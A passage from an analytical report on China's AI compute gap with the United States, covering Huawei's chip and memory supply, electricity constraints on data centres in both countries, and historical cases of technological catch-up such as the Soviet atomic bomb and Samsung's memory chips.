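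Other estimates are similar or lower. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). That is a rate of 1.1 million a year before the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter. McGuire also arrived at 4%, using a deliberately generous forecast of two million chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 1% to 2% of American output, according to the Hudson Institute.

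If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and divided them up as the Americans divide Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap would put them roughly 10 to 14 months behind, assuming effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. The measured lag is only four to eight months. Imported and rented chips explain some of the difference, and distillation may explain some too.

### Why the gap stays wide until 2028

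Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output depends on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. To estimate the Chinese supply, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65% in 2028, because other Chinese designers will compete for it. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

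On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors that multiply together:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total gap in compute | about 200× | about 100× |

The first row combines the number of wafers with the share of memory that works. The 2026 gap is far wider than the 25-fold gap above because it excludes the stockpile, smuggled memory and the chips with ordinary memory.

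If Huawei had as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Nvidia in 2026, it would trail Nvidia by less than threefold in total computing power. With equal memory in 2028, it would trail ninefold, because each Nvidia chip will do much more arithmetic with the same amount of memory. Nvidia gains from denser circuits every generation, while SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser than N+3. Memory is the main constraint now, but by 2028 the quality of SMIC's processors will matter nearly as much.

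The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read data from memory. Nvidia would ship 71 times as much bandwidth as Huawei in 2026 and 32 times as much in 2028. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate responses, so Chinese chips should be more useful for serving customers than for training models.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. In a scenario Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, at a cost of over $40 billion. Its output would then reach 11% of Nvidia's.

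#### What would have to be wrong

The forecast that CXMT will start making HBM in volume is the least certain part, and so far it looks too optimistic. Epoch AI assumed there would be enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. SemiAnalysis is also the source for the wafer forecasts on both sides of the comparison, so an error in its figures would affect the result.

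If the 1% forecast is too low, the most likely reason is that Huawei will keep making chips without HBM. The 750,000 such chips in 2026 alone equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published specifications that this would continue. But in September 2026 Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, and the name suggests a successor to the 950PR.

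If the 960PR also uses ordinary memory and matches one H100, at twice the 950's speed, Huawei would need ten million of them in 2028 to reach 10% of Nvidia's output. SMIC will make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so each chip needs about twice as much silicon, or four 400-square-millimetre dies. At a 45% yield, ten million chips would take about 42,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's expected advanced capacity in 2027. SMIC's capacity would therefore limit Huawei well before it matched Nvidia's output, and the chips would suit only some kinds of work.

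Other Chinese designers add somewhat to the total. IDC's figures imply that companies other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 740,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. But these companies need HBM too. If Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, the others together could make only about half as much as Huawei, which would raise China's total from 1% of Nvidia's output to perhaps 1.5%.

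The estimate could also be wrong about American output. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output will grow about fourfold in two years. If investment in AI collapsed and Nvidia still made only 23 million H100-equivalents in 2028, Huawei's one million would be 4% of Nvidia's output.

### Software and linked systems

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance, but its performance in practice depends heavily on software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is about twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often call CANN unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

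The software gap may shrink faster than the hardware gap. Much of CUDA's quality comes from the leading developers, whose heavy use of the chips shows Nvidia what breaks. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to. But they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that they can all send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Traffic that leaves the rack is about nine times slower. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips in eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips per rack. The Straits Times reports that Huawei plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips.

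Distant chips in a SuperPoD communicate over links they share with thousands of others, so the system works well only if software can keep most of the traffic between neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models are a promising use, because the experts can sit on many chips and exchange only very small messages. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of a SuperPoD to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would handle a large training run.

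Large systems also use up a limited supply of chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, enough for about 20 SuperPoDs, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

In 2026 several companies said they had trained large models on Chinese hardware. The food delivery company Meituan made the most detailed claim, saying it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible.

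LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only about 48 billion for any one token, and it learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and by six, the approximation that Mertens and colleagues also used, gives the training compute:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or a similar chip. A 910B can do about 376 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Huawei has reported reaching 30% of its chips' peak speed in a large training run. At that rate, 50,000 chips would finish training in about 20 days without interruptions. Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts limit them to making progress 40% to 75% of the time, and estimates about 33 days.

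So the claim is plausible, although nobody outside Meituan can verify it and the company has not said how long the run took. Independent tests put LongCat well below the frontier, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The chips may also not be entirely domestic, because some may contain dies from the reserve that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of export controls.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek. Huawei said its chips supported DeepSeek's V4 model, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for part of the training, without saying which part. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve all of DeepSeek's customers and do much of the training after pretraining, but finds no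 proof that V4 was pretrained on them.

Cunningham considers Liang's four-to-one ratio fair for answering users. For training a frontier model, Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful work as an Ascend 950DT, though it is only about five times as fast by its specifications. If the rest of Huawei's chips fall short to the same degree, its 2026 output can do about 2% as much training work as Nvidia's, instead of nearly 4%.

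Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pretrain a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. Since the final run is a small part of the work of developing a model, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. Huawei will make enough for a few such projects. China can probably train a model of K3's class on its own chips, but it would take longer, and American developers would have moved on to newer models by then.

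### The case for catching up after 2030

#### More memory

CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and is building or planning enough capacity to exceed 600,000 in total. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers together reach two million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 14 times as many as in 2026 and several times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

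That would end the absolute shortage for today's kind of model, but whether it would close the gap depends on how fast Nvidia's output grows. Huawei would then be making 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew fourfold again between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's output would be 3% to 4% of Nvidia's, the same as now. China would gain ground this way only if American supply grew more slowly.

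#### Stacked circuits

Huawei cannot print much finer circuits, so it plans to stack one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The technique bonds the copper contacts of two dies directly together, giving signals short vertical routes. Huawei hopes by 2031 to fit as many transistors into each square millimetre of chip area as a single-layer chip made with a process three or four generations ahead of SMIC's.

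Huawei is stacking circuits first in phone chips, which are small and run cool. It says the first one, in 2026, is 54% denser than its predecessor. The first Ascend AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030.

Yield is a large obstacle. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Bonding two untested dies would produce a working pair 49% of the time for the phone chip and 1% to 2% of the time for the large one. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them or by using smaller ones. With 400-square-millimetre dies, 12% of untested pairs would work. Heat is harder to avoid, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip draws about ten.

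China can still import most of the bonding machines, though the United States restricts some of the tools for connecting more than two layers. But Nvidia is expected to stack circuits too, in 2028, using a much denser process.

#### Home-built lithography

The last route is for China to make its own advanced lithography machines. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) says that Chinese EUV prototypes are reportedly partly complete, but most likely far from reliable or fully working. It puts Chinese processors three to five years behind TSMC's and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030.

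Until then, China depends on DUV machines and the foreign companies that sell and upgrade them. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines can print millions of advanced processor dies in 2026, and warn that the number will grow unless the United States and its allies restrict further sales and upgrades. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan explained that his think tank projects that halting tool exports now could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

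Both groups want tighter controls, so they have reason to stress the importance of imported tools. Controls may also speed up China's efforts to replace those tools, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the push for domestic replacements now extends to materials and lithography. Even a Chinese DUV machine would weaken a ban on tools. An EUV machine would help China more, but only once it could consistently print wafers with few defects, because SMIC cannot use finer circuits profitably if most of the dies fail.

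## Does electricity hold back the followers or the leaders?

China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). By 2030 it aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than the whole European Union has now. OpenAI calls the difference an "electron gap" and says the United States cannot keep its lead in AI while the gap lasts. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. Both need power for their own data centres, and OpenAI made its claim while asking Washington to speed up the building of new capacity.

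### Why American data centres wait

The American problem is mostly connecting to the grid. Before a grid operator connects a power plant or a data centre, it simulates the effect on the grid at peak demand to identify which lines need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) explains that operators take requests in order of arrival, so serious projects wait behind speculative ones. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo later studies. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

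In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait for power is up to seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Transformers, the devices that change voltage between power lines and buildings, now take four or five years to arrive, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom (NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*). China is the largest maker of transformers.

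CSIS concludes that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing, and says the big cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. But Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says the United States will "probably" keep up with demand, because anyone who can pay for the chips can pay for the power.

Some of the alarm comes from misread growth rates. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that data centres' power demand has grown 19% a year since 2000 and the grid only 2%. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* misread this as demand ten times larger than supply. But data centres made up only about 5% of national demand in 2025, so 19% growth adds roughly 1% to that demand each year, half of what the grid adds. At those rates, data centres would take all of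 the grid's growth by about 2030.

Supply is tighter than that, because other demand is growing too and much of the new capacity is solar. According to CSIS, the largest American grid operator counts only 13% of a solar farm's rated capacity, and 34% of an onshore wind farm's, when it plans for peak demand. On that measure, American capacity has barely grown since 2010.

### What cheap power is worth

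Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of how much cheap electricity helps. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 170 megawatts, 81,000 H100-equivalents and $6.4 billion, and expects about 104,000 H100-equivalents once another building opens in late December. A year at full power would use:

170,000 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.5 billion kWh

At 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity costs $75 million to $150 million a year. If the site lasts five years, its chips and buildings cost $1.28 billion a year, so electricity adds only 6% to 12%.

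The 170 megawatts covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, but data centres on average draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Together, these corrections could lower the bill by up to 28% or raise it by up to 20%. The low price is realistic. A project in Zhongwei, in north-west China, gets renewable power for 0.36 yuan (5.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, about 45% of the price in eastern China, according to the state newspaper Global Times.

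If Huawei got its electricity for free, it could spend the savings on 6% to 12% more hardware. With effective compute growing 15- to 50-fold a year, the extra hardware would shorten a follower's lag by between five days and about two weeks, assuming there were more chips to buy.

Global Times makes electricity sound far more important, quoting industry insiders who say it often accounts for more than 60% of a data centre's operating costs. This can be true, because operating costs leave out the price of the chips. In the newspaper's own example, a data centre with 10,000 chips of 400 watts each would save about 16.4 million yuan ($2.4 million) a year at Zhongwei's electricity price. If the chips cost $20,000 each, that is about 1% of their purchase price.

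### Weaker chips use more power

Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, uses about 0.85 kilowatts, based on the 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Huawei needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same theoretical compute because SMIC's older processes make less efficient chips. At 5.4 cents a kilowatt-hour, it pays about as much for electricity per unit of compute as an American data centre paying 13 cents.

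The Colossus 2 figure is more reliable than the Horinger figure. SpaceX's stock market filing gives chip counts and power for each group of chips, and satellite images of the cooling equipment match them. For Horinger, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips are inside. The estimated ratio of power to compute there stays almost constant as new buildings open, which suggests that it comes from the specifications of the assumed chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, more than from measurement.

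According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if the Horinger figure were too high by that factor and the Colossus 2 figure too low by the same factor, Huawei's site would still use about a quarter more power per unit of compute than Colossus 2.

Newer Huawei chips may not reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. The next building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950s, would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

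A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate this waste if it has enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 with chips like those at Horinger would take about 2.3 gigawatts instead of 0.95, and the extra 1.4 gigawatts is about a thousandth of the capacity China plans to build by 2030. But matching it would also take 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

Cheap electricity does not make up for expensive chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $32,000. Spread over five years, the difference is $9,400 a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is more than 12 times the annual cost of electricity per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2.

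### How American developers get round the grid

According to Works in Progress, xAI's first Colossus could draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. For Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law organisations sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running them without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May. When the NAACP asked a court to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

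CSIS says that rented generators like xAI's cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant, but they are still worth the money to a developer that already has chips. Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power, so an extra 10 cents for each would add about $830 million a year. Leaving the $35.8 billion site idle for six months would waste about $3.6 billion, assuming it lasts five years. The generators also affect neighbours. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked near the first Colossus after the generators arrived.

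Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on on-site turbines, according to TechRadar. That is less than half a percent of its $895 billion in spending commitments.

Turbines are scarce, though. CSIS wrote that manufacturers already had orders extending past 2028, so a plant ordered when CSIS wrote this would probably not run until 2030 or later. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

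An AI data centre's power demand can swing widely in a short time, which gas plants handle badly. The IEA therefore expects on-site batteries to become critical for new AI data centres, and Colossus 2 already has them.

Grids must be able to meet peak demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky reports that data centres could free 76 gigawatts of American capacity by cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, all at peak times. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. For Colossus 2, it would mean about $18 million worth of idle hardware a year. According to CFR, a Duke University report similarly found room for roughly 100 gigawatts without new power plants or lines.

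Ostrovsky also notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The rules are part of the difficulty. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that grid planners assume every site will draw full power when the grid is most strained, and that no framework rewards large customers for cutting back when power is scarce.

### Has power delayed a frontier project?

Electricity supply has not stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for an AI data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (Epoch AI). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, grew from 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026 to about 0.8 in November. By then Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, at about 1.04 gigawatts, had overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest.

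The best-documented threat to a frontier project is in New Mexico, where Oracle is due to rent a data centre for OpenAI that would run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of gas-fed fuel cells. The state refused permits for the site's gas pipeline, and the pipeline slipped about six months to February 2027. Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, which lets it delay payments if the site misses its 2028 date, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). Oracle says the project remains on schedule, and it's unclear whether the pipeline delay will make the computing late.

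Many other American projects will arrive late or never. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 to 2030, out of 300 announced, and expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the 2027–28 capacity past its planned year. But many of the projects that won't be built were never firm plans. Developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of connections, often by filing the same project with several utilities. When the utility company Exelon began demanding financial commitments, the data centre load it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to 11, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*.

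Western followers compete for the same grid connections and turbines as the leaders, so a follower that finds power faster could gain on them. xAI did this, but it led only briefly, and Anthropic now rents part of its Colossus 2 data center.

### China's own limits

Chinese data centres also wait for grid connections. More than half of China's data centre projects are now in the north and north-west, where power is cheap, and in some areas connecting a site can take longer than building it, according to Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg and its research arm BloombergNEF. DeepSeek and Z.ai are each building sites of at least a gigawatt there. Grid operators are wary of the added risk, partly because data centres' peak demand is hard to forecast (AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026)).

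Wind and solar power are also poorly suited to data centres. Owners want expensive chips to run day and night, but solar output stops in the evening and batteries usually run down after a few hours. New data centres in China's national computing hubs must cover more than 80% of their yearly electricity with renewables, but they can meet the target with certificates and still draw coal power at night.

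Some Chinese developers are leaving the public grid too. The energy company Envision is building a campus in Ulanqab for up to three gigawatts, with its own wind farms, solar farms and batteries, according to Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur*. Others are running pilot projects that could move non-urgent computing to hours when renewable power is abundant, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026).

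Some Chinese data centres have space and power but not enough chips or customers. Operators around Horinger have reportedly filled only about 76% of their racks. Beijing now sets minimum rates of use for data centres in the hubs and must approve large projects before construction starts. China has demand for computing in general, since Moonshot had to turn customers away in July. But remote western sites are poorly placed for services that need instant replies, and the best chips are hard to get anywhere in China.

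### What could change by 2030

For now, electricity slows the leaders more than the Chinese followers. American developers lose months and pay extra for power, but still set records. All the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.9 gigawatts at Horinger's rate of power use, or 3.2 at the rate of its next building. China plans to add roughly 300 gigawatts of generating capacity each year, so more electricity would barely shorten a Chinese developer's lag.

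This could change if Chinese chipmaking recovers. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030 has 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would need 25 to 65 gigawatts at 2.1 to 3.6 kilowatts each. All the world's AI data centres together had about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Running 65 gigawatts all year would take about 570 billion kilowatt-hours. Global Times reports official projections of 800 billion for all of China's computing centres in 2030, but BloombergNEF expects only 329 billion for its data centres. China would then benefit from its ability to build power stations and lines quickly, but slow connections in the west would be an obstacle.

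According to Ostrovsky, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, and a single training run could need 10, more than the largest American power plant produces. Developers could spread a run across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. TechRadar expects the shortage of chips and memory to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, which would leave power as the tighter limit. It also cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that a lack of power could halt new construction by 2030.

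A power shortage that slowed the leaders would help only followers whose compute kept growing. American followers would face the same shortage. Chinese developers would gain the most if Huawei's factories had caught up by then. Otherwise, China would lack the chips to use most of its spare electricity.

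## What decided earlier races to catch up in other technologies?

China's spare electricity will help its AI developers only if its chipmakers catch up. In the earlier races described below, the followers had the leader's designs from the start or could get them. Their results differed mostly because of what they still had to make or buy.

### What copying costs

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what imitation costs. They asked American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery about 48 new products. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the inventing firm estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as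 long.

Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original did. For one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the inventor had know-how from making similar products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and they gave less protection than people assumed. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%.

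A one-third saving in cost is small next to the several-fold saving in compute that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. But Mansfield counted the whole cost of bringing a product to market, including the factory, which an imitator has to pay for no matter how much it knows about the product.

All these imitators were also established firms with some skill in the field. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm can use outside knowledge only if it already has related knowledge, which comes largely from doing its own research. In their model, a firm may therefore spend more on research when knowledge leaks from its rivals, because it has more to learn. This effect is strongest where learning is hard, as when a field moves fast or important knowledge is unwritten. Both are true of frontier AI. A firm that stays out of a field too long may also lose the ability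 to recognise valuable new ideas, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout.

The historian Alexander Gerschenkron was more optimistic about followers, at least when they were countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argues that a late industrialiser develops differently "by the very virtue of its backwardness". It can borrow the most advanced technology, build large plants and grow in a faster spurt than the leader did. It also finds substitutes for what it lacks. Large banks supplied the capital for German industry, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state supplied more of it.

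Fishlow (2003), reviewing *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, points out that Gerschenkron's theory explains little about the many countries that tried to develop and failed. The AI histories have the same weakness, because nearly all the followers they record got close to the leaders.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, after about three and a half years of work. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. The lag shrank to three years for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which the Americans first tested in 1952 and the Soviets in 1955.

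The first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of it. The chief Soviet designer, Yulii Khariton, later said that he and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

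Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though probably more slowly. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, so they could judge whether the stolen reports made sense. Wellerstein (2015), in the comments on *Why spy?*, says it is hard to estimate how much time the spying saved, because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the fissile material, which they mostly had to figure out on their own.

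#### Uranium

Plutonium comes from a reactor, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs tens of tons of it. According to The New York Review of Books, a graphite reactor like the American one would have needed much more uranium than the Soviet project could get during the war. In May 1945, Kurchatov's Soviet laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide.

*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how the Soviets made up the shortage. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, followed the Red Army into Germany and found more than 100 tons of uranium that a company had hidden in a town called Neustadt. Soviet teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, which held roughly 250 tons of uranium if it was all oxide. The first experimental reactor took 46 tons and the first plutonium reactor 150, so the German supply was enough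 to start both. Kurchatov believed that the German uranium saved a year.

The United States deliberately caused part of the Soviet uranium shortage. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had set up a trust that controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which significantly hampered the Soviets. The trust is probably the closest historical parallel to today's controls on AI chips. Its effect wore off once governments had a reason to look for uranium, which turned out to be fairly common. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

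#### Plutonium

Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and by then ore was no longer the main problem. The plutonium reactor received its first uranium only in 1948, and then faults closed it. Holloway says it was closed for a year, but the stoppage was probably shorter, because a full year hardly fits between the first loading and the test in August 1949. Enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, went worse. The Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway says their first bomb would have used uranium if they had had it earlier. So the date of the test depended on when the first of the two materials was ready, even though the design had been available for four years.

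By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a Russian account, Holloway (2004) notes that the hurry also damaged the environment and workers' health.

The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the atomic bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, counting from August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority. Mansfield's ratio of imitation time to invention time is about 1.15 in this case, against an average of 0.70. Some of the difference reflects the state of the country after the war, which had killed 26 or 27 million of its people.

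American experts expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that they would probably need 15 to 20 years, and in September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, including the uranium shortage and the ruined industry, but wrongly assumed that the Soviet economy would work under normal conditions, when Stalin was willing to sacrifice everything else to the bomb.

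### Soviet chips and computers

Soviet engineers made their first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, only a few years after the Americans. AI Under Heaven retells a story from *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the industry, in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled chip from Texas and ordered them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy of copying kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place.

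The same happened with computers. After IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build machines that could run the same software, and the first appeared in the early 1970s. The policy gave them a large library of programs but drew money and engineers away from original Soviet designs, some of which had been good.

In the mid-1980s, American intelligence still judged Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors to be about five years behind the originals. Two decades of copying had not shortened the lag. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, so a leading chip had nearly six times as many transistors as one five years behind.

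Having a sample chip is only a limited help in copying it. An engineer can grind it down layer by layer and photograph the circuit, but the photographs do not show how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were or how the factory kept dust off the wafers. These conditions determine how many of the chips work. Factories learn the right conditions mainly by making many chips and tracing the faults, and Soviet factories, which sold mostly to the military, made far fewer chips than American or Japanese factories.

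Soviet factories were also short of machines. From around 1950 the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. Soviet agents smuggled in some machines, but without the manufacturers' engineers and spare parts needed to keep them running.

Manufacturing know-how and equipment were therefore the inputs that limited catching up. The country lacked both throughout, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Central planning may also explain part of the failure, because factory managers who had to meet output targets had little reason to stop the line and experiment.

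### South Korean memory chips

Samsung announced in early 1983 that it would make DRAM, the main memory used in computers. It had made only simple chips until then, and American and Japanese companies were about four years ahead. Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron, a small American company, and manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. It hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chip companies, opened a laboratory in California, and bought its machines on the open market. It had a working chip by the end of 1983.

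Samsung's lag in memory chips shrank with each generation. It was about two years behind with the 256-kilobit chip and about one year behind with the one-megabit chip. In 1992 it was among the first with a 64-megabit chip, and by 1993 it was the largest maker of memory. The chip dates come from companies' own announcements of working samples, and mass production came later. But Samsung's market share confirms that it had caught up.

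Samsung had to pay royalties on its chip designs after Texas Instruments sued it over patents in 1986, but surviving the slumps cost it more. Memory prices collapsed in 1985, and Intel, which had pioneered the product, stopped making it. Samsung lost money for several years and kept building factories. It could do this because it belonged to a conglomerate with profits from other businesses, and because the Korean government steered cheap credit to such groups. This fits Gerschenkron's account of how latecomers finance industry. Samsung also kept investing in the early 1990s, when Japanese companies were cutting back. It moved early to 200-millimetre wafers, which have 78% more area than the 150-millimetre wafers then in use.

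Samsung was also lucky that in 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that kept Japanese memory prices up, which helped other sellers. Memory also suited a follower because one company's chip could replace another's and buyers chose mostly on price. Buyers could switch to Korean memory chips without rewriting software, whereas switching from Nvidia's AI chips to Huawei's requires rewriting it.

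At first, Samsung was limited by know-how, which it could get through licensing and hiring. After that, the limit was money to keep investing through the slumps, and its competitors ran short of money first.

### What carries over to AI

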